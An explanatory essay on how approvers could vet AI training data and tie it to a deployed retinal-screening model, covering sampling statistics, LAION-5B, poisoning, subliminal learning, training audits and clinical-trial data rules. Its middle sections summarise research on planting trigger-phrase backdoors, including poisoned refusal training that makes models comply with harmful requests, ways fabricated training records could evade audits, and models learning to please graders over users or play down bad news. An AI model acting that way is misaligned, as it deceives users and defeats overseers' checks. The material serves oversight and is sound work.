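The company in the specimen file built its software on a public model that had learned from everyday photographs. Specialists could regrade a good share of the company's 82,000 retinal photographs, but the public model may have learned from billions of pictures that nobody has looked through. Text is no easier to inspect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small language models on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 250 words a minute, about 14,000 people would need a full working year to read that much.

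An approver can instead review where the data came from, run software filters over all of it, compare it with lists of known illegal material, and have people read a random sample.

### China's rules for training data

China has set specific numbers for several of these checks. A government standards committee, TC260, published the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024 and then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a full English translation.

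The developer first checks each source, whether a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. Before collecting anything, the developer examines a random sample and may not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer samples again after collection and applies the same limit. The developer also may not use data from a commercial supplier that can't provide evidence of the data's origin and quality.

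The developer must then filter all the data. To assess the result, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images and so on), and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass. The software can use a classification model or a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the developer updates every week.

An item passes if it contains none of the listed risks. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of TC260-003, lists 31 risks. They include terrorism, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also harm to the national image. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* notes that "safety" in the draft of a companion standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. An approver in another country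 could keep the sampling procedure and replace the list.

The list would need changes for medicine anyway. Its entry on grossly inaccurate content applies only to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, and content under that entry doesn't count toward the 5% limit on sources. Another entry, on "false and harmful information", might cover some bad medical advice.

### What a sample of 4,000 can show

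A sample of 4,000 measures common problems well. If 3% of a dataset is bad, the readers will find about 120 bad items, and the 95% confidence interval will be roughly 2.5% to 3.6%. They can be fairly sure that the dataset meets the 96% requirement. But a dataset of 100 million documents can meet that requirement and still contain 4 million bad ones.

Rare problems are much harder to find. If a dataset contains *k* harmful documents and the approver reads a random fraction *f* of it, the chance of finding at least one is:

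1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose a training set of 100 million documents contains 250 harmful ones. The table is based on the assumption that a reader spends a minute on each document, works 2,000 hours a year, and always recognises a harmful one.

| Documents read | Chance of finding at least one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 67 hours |
| 100,000 | 22% | 10 months |
| 1.2 million | 95% | 10 years |
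| 10 million | almost 100% | 83 years |

If 250 of 100 million documents were bad, reviewers who read a random sample of 1.2 million would typically find only three of them. If they read 4,000 and found no bad documents, the rule of three would let them conclude, with about 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 75,000 of the 100 million were bad.

Software can easily scan 10 million documents, but it may not detect the harmful ones. If 250 of the documents are harmful and the software detects one in ten of those it scans, scanning a random 10% sample has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If it detects one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 22%. Scanning every document would raise these chances, which is a good reason to use sampling to check the filters, not to replace them.

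Filters also flag harmless documents. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million documents are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of them but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would remove 9,900 harmful documents and about a million harmless ones, and miss 100 harmful documents. There would be too many flagged documents to review by hand, so the developer would have to accept losing the harmless ones or run a second, more careful filter on the flagged documents.

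Sampling each source separately works better if the harmful documents are concentrated. If all 250 are on one website with 5,000 pages, reading 100 random pages from that site has a better than 99% chance of finding one. But if the dataset draws on a million websites, reading 100 pages from each would mean reading the whole dataset. The approver therefore has to choose which sources to sample, such as websites that anyone can edit.

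The approver should also draw the sample. Under the Chinese standard, the developer can draw it, although regulators and outside assessors can use the same methods. The public random number that Mbodji and colleagues proposed for code datasets would work here too.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, says it ran its own filters for illegal content before releasing its data.

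In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B index linked to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse (Fortune, 2023). Outside organisations had confirmed about a third of them (404 Media, *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*). The researchers used digital fingerprints to find illegal images and examined only part of the index, so the true number was probably higher (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023).

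The suspected images made up about one entry in 1.8 million. A random sample of 4,000 would have had roughly a 0.2% chance of including one. Fingerprint matching can check every entry and spares staff from viewing images that are illegal to possess in many countries.

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, after comparing the index with lists of links and image fingerprints from child-protection organisations. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links. LAION claims only to have removed "known links" to suspected material. Matching can't find an image that nobody has reported, and it can miss altered copies of known ones.

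The new release also did not change models already trained on the old one. For the retinal company, an approver could ask whether the public model the company started from was trained on LAION-5B and, if so, which version. The approver would also need fingerprints of the pictures the model's developer downloaded, because a website's owner can change the picture behind a link.

### Poisoned documents

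The people who posted the LAION images were probably not trying to influence AI models. In data poisoning, someone deliberately places material in a training set to change how the model behaves. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to try to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger was a particular phrase, and the intended behaviour was producing gibberish.

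The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. At 0.1% of the tokens, a figure from earlier research, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

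This is a problem for any rule that caps the percentage of bad content. A dataset could be 99.9% clean, meet the Chinese standard and still contain enough poisoned data to change a model. Testing the finished model may not help much either, because it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger phrase. The Chinese standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, but an inspector who doesn't know the phrase can easily miss one.

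The number 250 warrants caution. Gibberish output is only a nuisance, and a filter for low-quality text might have caught documents full of random words. Some current models also have trillions of parameters, far more than the models in the experiment. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. However, Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then made the model comply with such requests, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

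Poisoned medical text is harder to filter because it can look like any other medical text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber et al. (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public collection of text, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in one experiment, 2,000 false articles about vaccines among 100 billion tokens increased harmful content by 4.8%. According to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025), a model corrupted this way is hard to detect.

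A doctor would probably recognise one of these articles, but only if she came across it. If the dataset had 100 million documents, a random sample of 4,000 would have about an 8% chance of including at least one of the 2,000 articles. An approver of a medical model could reasonably require the developer to take its medical text only from named journals and health agencies. This would leave less text to check, but the model could still pick up false claims from general web pages unless the developer filtered those too.

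### Harmless-looking data that pass on a trait

In the cases discussed so far, a reader who came across the harmful item would have some chance of recognising it. With subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the dataset may contain no item that a reader could identify as harmful.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a copy of the original model, the "student", on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than before. Researchers have since seen the effect with computer code and written reasoning. Developers often train models on the output of other models, so an approver needs to know when this can happen.

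*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training the student to imitate those numbers shifts its activity in much the same direction, which also changes how it talks about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

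This explains why the teacher and student usually have to share the same base model. Models represent ideas in different ways, so a shift that means "owls" in one may mean nothing in another. It also explains why some traits don't transfer. In one model, pushing the internal activity in the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't make it prefer those animals, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

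The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original model and training a small add-on. The effect was weak if the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with this kind of training.

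Even small changes in wording can weaken the effect. Before training, Nief and colleagues' model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training, the figure rose to 50.4% with the opening instructions used in training, but only to 12.9% without any. An approver should therefore test a model with the instructions it will have in use. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models they trained through the company's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method that service uses, so nobody outside the company can say whether the same limits apply there.

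The trait can last through several generations of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) examines chains in which each student becomes the next teacher, and reports that once a trait reaches the first student, it fades only slowly. The trait can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student may pick up a related trait, so a test for only the teacher's trait can miss the effect.

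An approver would do better to ask which model produced the data (the teacher), whether the new model (the student) has the same base model, and what problems the teacher had, because reading more of the numbers wouldn't help. China's companion standard on training data already covers part of this. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted data security specifications for generative artificial intelligence pre-training standards*, AI-written examples for fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model) should include a record of the model's version and the date. If the student shares a base model with a teacher that has a serious known fault, an approver could refuse the data or require the developer to use a different teacher.

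### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some true and well-written documents are also unsuitable for training because a model trained on them could help someone cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data to remove documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons would prevent a language model from learning the subject.

"Deep Ignorance" describes a two-step filter for removing text about biological threats from training data. The first step cleared any document containing fewer than two terms from a list, which was about 92% of the main training data. In the second step, a small language model trained on expert-labelled documents judged the rest. Together, the two steps took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed everything the first had flagged, including a good deal of ordinary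 science.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about the dangerous material, with no noticeable loss of general ability. On one form of the test, they did no better than chance. They still lacked most of this knowledge after the researchers trained them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Resistance to retraining is especially important for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them and the developer can't recall them.

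The multiple-choice test behind these results first had to be corrected, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Even the improved test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

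In tests, a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when given one, so a model that can search the web could find much of what its developer removed. Adding another safeguard made it harder for the model to use such passages, but no combination of safeguards worked when the model was both trained further and given the text.

Removing documents also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own computers could keep the sensitive documents in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. An approver could extend this idea by grading biological data. Anyone could train on the lowest grade, only approved laboratories could use the next, and the most dangerous data would stay out of training. Somebody would have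 to assign the grades, and grading would do little to restrict documents that are already freely available online.

Filtering may work less well for skills than for facts. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed the material from both the training text and the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

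*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts roughly doubled the failure rate, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. This is unsurprising, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming.

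An approver should ask for a comparison like Moonshot's between the two versions of the model, which is much more informative than a list of deleted files. An approver who saw only the list might have concluded that the model was now safe to release. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their data, but that none has given precise details of what it removed or how it measured success. Training a very large model twice would be expensive, so the approver might accept a comparison between two smaller models, along with a direct test of what the full-sized model can do.

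## Tying the approved data to the deployed model

The approver needs a way to connect the approved files to the software that the clinics use. Suppose the approver accepts version 3 of the company's photographs but refuses 6,000 pictures from a fifth hospital because nobody can say who graded them. The company could still add those pictures before training, either deliberately or because an engineer's script pointed to an old folder, and the finished model might look much the same.

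### Fingerprints, training records and secure chips

The easiest method is to compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each photograph. This is a stronger version of the short code that reveals duplicate photographs, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint. The company can combine the fingerprints of all 82,000 photographs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint represents the dataset. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the company prove later that one photograph belonged to the approved set by revealing about 17 fingerprints and no other photographs. The whole process takes minutes, but it establishes only which files the approver examined, and the company might have trained on others.

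A record of the training itself goes further. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that starts with fingerprints of the list of training documents and of the untrained model. After each training step, or at intervals, the developer adds the step number, the documents used and a fingerprint of the updated model. If the developer also signs each entry and includes the previous entry's fingerprint in it, nobody can rewrite an old entry undetected, though a dishonest developer could still write a false one. Because the ledger fingerprints the documents' ID numbers and not their contents, the company could swap the photograph behind a number, so an approver should insist on fingerprints of the photographs themselves.

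Secure hardware makes false entries harder to write. The chip maker builds a secret key into the processor, which runs the training program in an area that the machine's owner can't alter. The processor then signs a statement linking the program and data to the finished model, and the approver checks the signature with the maker's public key. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast, but it requires trust in the chip maker and in the design of the protected area. The company also has to use suitable chips from the start, because nobody can add the signature afterwards.

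### Retraining part of the model

An auditor can avoid relying on the chip by rerunning some of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the problem of "proof of training data", in which a developer has to convince a checker that a particular dataset produced a particular model. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, and the result would never match exactly because of small differences in hardware.

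Choi and colleagues therefore ask the developer to hand over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer claims to have used next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance each moved from the starting checkpoint

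If the developer reported a stretch of training truthfully, repeating it gives a small error. Repeating every stretch would take too much compute, so a second test that needs less compute covers the whole run. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the developer invented a checkpoint, the advantage doesn't appear on the text the model had supposedly just trained on.

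A dishonest developer might instead work backwards, looking for an innocent dataset that could have produced the same model. To prevent this, the developer has to calculate the random seed for training from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here *H* computes a fingerprint, *d₁* to *dₐ* are the training examples, ∘ joins codes end to end, and *r* is a random number that the developer picks. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. Replacing a single photograph would scramble that order, so the saved checkpoints would no longer match it.

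In one experiment, researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one stretch of a language model's training. The test that takes little compute missed it, because an auditor can't test for text that the developer never disclosed. An unusually large change in the model showed which stretch to retrain, and retraining it revealed the addition. But this method doesn't catch very small additions, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. The auditor also needs the developer's data and model, and must own computers that can run the same training.

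An auditor who retrains stretches at random can calculate the odds of catching a fake. If the developer fabricated a share *s* of the stretches and the auditor retrains *k* of them, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, put the chance of catching at least one at:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 10% of the stretches of training are fake, an auditor who checks 29 at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 1% are fake, the auditor needs to check 299 for the same chance. The random draw has to come after the developer has committed to the checkpoints, or the developer could fake only the stretches that nobody will check. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for odd patterns in the training statistics, but none of their statistical detectors could tell a fabricated run from an honest one if the fabricator copied genuine statistics.

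Honest reruns differ slightly too because, as *OVIG* (2026) notes, different processors can add the same numbers in a different order. The auditor has to allow for some error, so a small enough change to the data could go undetected.

The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) keeps a signed record of every update to the model on the developer's own computers and reruns about 1% of the updates. When the researchers spread inserted, removed or swapped data evenly through a run, the software almost always detected any amount large enough to poison a model. Changes concentrated in a few updates would be much easier to miss. If each altered update has a 1% chance of a rerun, the software has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 altered updates, but only about a 10% chance if there are 10. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the signing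 program. This is a strong assumption if the developer is determined to cheat, because the program runs on the developer's machine with only scrambled code to protect it.

### Proofs that keep the data private

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data or the model. Checking the proof usually takes seconds, but producing it is slow. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, so 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one processor. That system covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on, and doesn't prove how the original model was trained. Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves full training, takes about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, an older image-recognition network, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

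Another system, ZkAudit, first proves that a committed dataset produced a committed model. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), auditors can then request further calculations without seeing the dataset or the model. An approver could use a system like this to ask how many training photographs came from each camera.

Some "proofs of training" don't show what data a model was trained on. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor picks test questions, then proves the model's score on them. This stops the developer from adjusting the model to the questions, but the model could have been trained on any dataset. The developer also sees the questions, so the auditor can't safely reuse them.

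The table shows how far researchers have tested four of these methods.

| Method | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap test on 1% of the data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining |
| Random retraining and statistics (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one full training run |
| Signed records with reruns (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time |
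| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters, add-on only | About 1,000 times the training step |

None of these tests used a model close in size to the largest current ones, which have trillions of parameters. Retinal software is a much easier case, because a model that sorts photographs can be small enough to train on a single computer. The approver could run the final training itself, using its own copy of the approved photographs and the company's code, and certify the resulting model. It would still have to check that the starting model was the public one named in the file.

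The approver also needs to know that clinics use the certified model. If the software runs on a computer in the clinic, an inspector can compare the software's fingerprint with the one on the certificate. That won't work for a product like iPredict-DR, which the FDA cleared in July 2026. It sends the photographs to a server for analysis. An inspector could instead submit photographs with known results through an ordinary clinic account and check whether the results have changed. But the software reports only whether it detected more than mild disease, so the inspector would need many borderline photographs to notice a small change in the model.

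### Same data, different models

Even perfect proof that a model was trained on the approved data gives only limited assurance about how it will behave. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes groups of models trained on the same data in the same way, except for details such as the random seed. The models in each group had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data but behaved differently in stress tests, which changed the conditions. In one group, which graded retinal photographs, results varied more between the models on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

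D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" when the data and the test score don't determine which of many possible models training will produce. For example, one model might rely on small bleeds in the retina and another partly on the colour of the picture. Both could do well on photographs from a desktop camera, but a cheap portable camera that reproduces colours differently might cause errors only in the second.

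The specimen company has no training photographs from the portable camera, so the approver could ask it to train five versions of its software with different seeds and test them all on portable photographs. If their scores vary widely, a good score for one version is weak evidence about another trained on the same data. Approval should therefore name a particular model as well as a dataset. A company that retrains on the approved photographs has a new model and needs to test it again.

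### When a model learns from a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Much of the training data is the model's own attempts, which don't exist until training begins. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method of Choi and colleagues doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody can calculate a seed from data that don't exist yet.

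The approver could instead examine the tasks, the grader and the starting model, but sensible tasks can still teach bad behaviour. Suppose the retinal company adds an assistant to explain results to patients and trains it on their ratings. If patients prefer reassurance, the assistant may learn to play down bad news. The fault would be in the grader, so an approver who read only the list of tasks would miss it.

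A model may also learn to infer what its grader rewards and do that. This is hard to test because pleasing the grader usually looks the same as helping the user. If a model believes that its grader likes a certain programming style and starts using it, it may be assuming that users like that style too. To distinguish these cases, Højmark and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, July 2026) train models on invented documents that describe the grader and users as having opposite preferences. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and the later versions followed the grader's preferences more often.

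A plausible explanation for this is that a trick that works on one kind of task earns rewards only on that kind, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn them on any task. The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours such general strategies. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

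If that holds for real systems, adding more kinds of task to a training set could make a model more likely to serve its grader, even though approvers normally want the set to cover more conditions. I don't expect approvers to demand narrow training for this reason, since a narrowly trained model has its own problems. A better response would be to require the developer to keep the model's attempts and scores, then have people read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts to see how the model earned its rewards.

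### Planning for updates

Approved software rarely stays the same for long, because the company will collect more photographs and the clinics will buy new cameras. A company can get permission for software changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA covers in final guidance from August 2025. In the plan, the company describes each change, explains how it will make and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks.

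If the specimen company applied to sell its software in the United States, it might list two planned changes: retraining every year on photographs from new clinics, and adding a second portable camera with at least the same resolution and field of view. The FDA says that both kinds of change may be suitable for a plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a similar FDA example, in which a company could extend software that checks skin lesions to more smartphones if their cameras met minimum specifications, but couldn't use the plan to offer the product directly to patients. The retinal company would likewise need a new application to detect glaucoma.

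For each change, the plan specifies where the new training and test data will come from, how the company will keep the test data hidden, and what score the new version must reach, such as a sensitivity of at least 85% with each camera. The plan also covers how the company will tell clinics about the update, monitor the results and decide whether to go back to the old version. If the new version misses its target, the company can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

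The agency doesn't examine each new version before release, so the plan has to anticipate problems that build up over several updates. Under a rule that allows each version to be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points. The plan should require each version to be compared with the original and tested on data from patients not used in earlier tests.

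Without an authorised change plan, a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs another application. The FDA cleared iPredict-DR for one named camera and did not authorise a change plan. That application took just over seven months from receipt to decision, although one for only a new camera might be quicker. AEYE-DS was first cleared for a desktop camera, and a later clearance added a handheld one.

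European law relies more on reviewing changes as they arise. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, for example, a developer tells the notified body about an intended change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. The Act also lets developers of systems that keep learning after sale specify some changes at the first assessment. Case-by-case review lets the reviewer examine the actual data and results rather than a promise about them. Advance plans therefore work well for routine retraining but poorly for changes whose effects nobody can predict.

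### Drift and recall

Software can also get worse without changing, because the patients or equipment gradually stop resembling those in the approved data. Engineers call this drift. Clinics can easily notice a sudden rise in referrals but have trouble noticing missed cases, because they send those patients home.

To find the cases the software missed, someone has to regrade a sample of the patients it cleared. Suppose the clinics examine 10,000 people a year, 9% of them have disease needing referral, and specificity is 90%. At 90% sensitivity, a random sample of 1,000 cleared patients would contain about 11 missed cases. At 80% sensitivity, it would contain about 22. Random variation could obscure that difference in a single year, but the difference is large enough to justify a closer look.

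Sometimes the approver discovers that the dataset was bad from the beginning. A hospital might admit that students guessed thousands of labels, or a broker's photographs might turn out to be fakes. The approver then needs to know which models used the data. Fingerprints and training records are most useful here, because a register of them would let the approver search for every model trained on the withdrawn version.

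The right response depends on how the company used the data. If the training labels were bad but the software passed a sound test, the test result is still valid, and the clinics could reasonably keep using the software while the company retrains it. If the test labels were bad, the software may be fine, but nobody has good evidence that it is. The approver should then order a new test quickly and consider suspending the software until the results arrive, though suspension would leave some villagers with no eye examination.

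Going back to an earlier version helps only if the company trained that version without the bad data. The most reliable fix is to retrain from a clean starting point, and the company should have to prove that it left out the withdrawn photographs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed this kind of proof as unsolved in 2024. Liu and Sharma's system can now provide it for models of up to 2 billion parameters, if the developer gives the checker access to the training data and hasn't tampered with the signing program. For small retinal software, the approver could again do the retraining itself. If the bad data are in the public model that the company started from, every other company that built on that model has the same problem, and possibly none of them can retrain it.

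## How drug regulators vet clinical-trial data

Drug regulators have long had to judge data that companies collect about their own products. Their rules cover every step between the patient and the regulator, so anyone who changes a result is likely to leave a trace. Regulators approve the drug rather than the dataset, but they can refuse to rely on a trial whose data they don't trust.

A company that wants to sell a tablet to slow diabetic retinopathy might test it on 800 patients at 20 hospitals. Half of the patients would take a dummy pill, and neither they nor their doctors would know who was taking which. The company, known as the trial's sponsor, would follow the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's edition of an international standard. The main part took effect in the EU in July 2025. A second part, on trials that use data collected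 for other purposes, takes effect in January 2027.

### From the patient to a locked database

Before enrolling anyone, the sponsor writes a protocol that sets out who can take part, what staff will measure and which outcome it will use to judge whether the drug works. It also writes an analysis plan, including the grounds for excluding a patient, and registers the trial in a public database. Without these commitments, a sponsor could measure many outcomes and report only the best results. If the drug did nothing and the sponsor tested 20 unrelated outcomes, there would be a 64% chance of at least one apparent success at the usual 5% threshold.

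At each visit, a nurse writes the patient's eyesight score in the hospital's file, a source record, meaning the original that every later copy has to match. The nurse then enters the score in the trial's database. An audit trail, which should stay on at all times, records the first entry and every later change, with the date, the person who made it and usually the reason.

The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the database, because it could then alter results without being detected. The sponsor can change a hospital's entry only if it has a good reason, keeps a written record and gets the agreement of the doctor in charge beforehand. AI developers rarely work under such a rule. The retinal-software company could relabel 500 photographs on its own server without the four hospitals that supplied them finding out.

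Monitors compare a sample of the entries with the source records. The sponsor employs them, but they can't be involved in running the trial at the hospital they check. Statisticians also check the data from all the hospitals together for outliers, missing values and "unexpected lack of variability". People who invent measurements often make them too alike, so a hospital where nearly every patient has the same blood pressure deserves a visit. Under the guideline, sponsors should concentrate on the data that matter most, which in this trial means checking the eyesight scores and retinal gradings more closely than the patients' heights.

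After the last patient visit, staff settle any remaining queries and the sponsor restricts editing, which is called locking the database. Nobody reveals which patients took the drug until the database is locked, because someone who knows that a patient took it and did badly has a motive to find fault with that patient's record. Later changes should happen only in exceptional circumstances, with the doctor's authorisation, and the sponsor has to disclose them in the trial report.

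### What reaches the regulator

The sponsor sends the FDA two versions of the data, in formats designed by the nonprofit CDISC. The Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM) arranges the data as staff collected them, with separate tables for laboratory results, side effects and other categories. The Analysis Data Model (ADaM) holds the values used in the statistics, such as whether each patient's retinopathy got worse. The FDA generally requires both for trials that began after 17 December 2016. The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026) gives detailed instructions but is not itself binding.

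The sponsor should also send the computer code behind its main results. A reviewer who reads that 31% of patients got worse can then trace the figure to individual patients and to the forms that staff filled in. In the December 2025 edition of its guide, the FDA called such tracing one of the most problematic issues when companies convert older data to the standard formats.

Each patient keeps one identification number across every study of the drug. Companies often get this wrong, for example by adding zeros to the number in some files, and have to resubmit their data. The same rule would help an approver of AI datasets, since a simple search could then find any patient who was in both the training and test sets.

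A program checks the files when they arrive. Mezher (2021), in *FDA sets deadline for study data technical rejection criteria*, reported that from 15 September 2021 the FDA would reject any submission with a serious validation error. These errors include a missing start date, a wrongly tagged file and a missing table of patients' basic details. A sponsor could invent every patient and still pass these checks, but they ensure that reviewers can open any company's data with the same software and start work immediately.

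FDA statisticians rerun important analyses and try alternatives, such as counting every patient who dropped out as a treatment failure. European regulators have traditionally relied more on the company's own analysis, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a pilot project with patient-level data only in 2022.

Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals. Sponsors list every departure from the protocol, and the FDA looks for unusual patterns in those lists when choosing where to go. The choice matters because visits are rare. A US government watchdog estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years. At the hospital, an inspector can ask for patient 412's file, check that she exists and compare the eyesight score in the file with the one in the database.

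Sponsors conduct their own audits too, but the guideline advises regulators not to request the reports routinely. Auditors may write less candidly if they expect a regulator to read their reports. A dataset approver might likewise demand a company's internal reports only when it suspects serious wrongdoing.

### What one journal found in the raw data

Evidence from a medical journal suggests that patient-level data help reviewers detect false data. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, assessed 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, but in only 6 of the other 373 (2%).

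He coloured the cells of each spreadsheet to show repeated values, looked for runs of identical numbers and examined the digits after the decimal point. In one trial, which the journal had already published, he noticed copied blocks of data only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight. That spreadsheet took him more than 24 hours. Three other trials from one group of authors shared some patients, with details such as their ages changed.

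The 44% is more alarming because Carlisle did not look only at suspicious trials. At first he did, requesting spreadsheets for 16 of 314 trials and finding false data in half of them. From March 2019, the journal routinely requested spreadsheets from authors in seven countries that submitted many papers. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, add that it also requested them for every trial it had provisionally accepted. Carlisle found false data in about 43% of the 137 spreadsheets he received in this second period, so his early suspicions hardly affected the overall figure.

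The choice of countries could have affected it more. The table gives Carlisle's counts of trials with false data for the five countries that submitted the most trials.

| Where the trial took place | No patient-level data | Patient-level data |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1 of 40 | 26 of 56 |
| South Korea | 1 of 65 | 6 of 22 |
| India | 1 of 31 | 7 of 13 |
| Japan | 0 of 24 | 2 of 11 |
| Egypt | 3 of 22 | 9 of 10 |
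| **All countries** | **6 of 373 (2%)** | **67 of 153 (44%)** |

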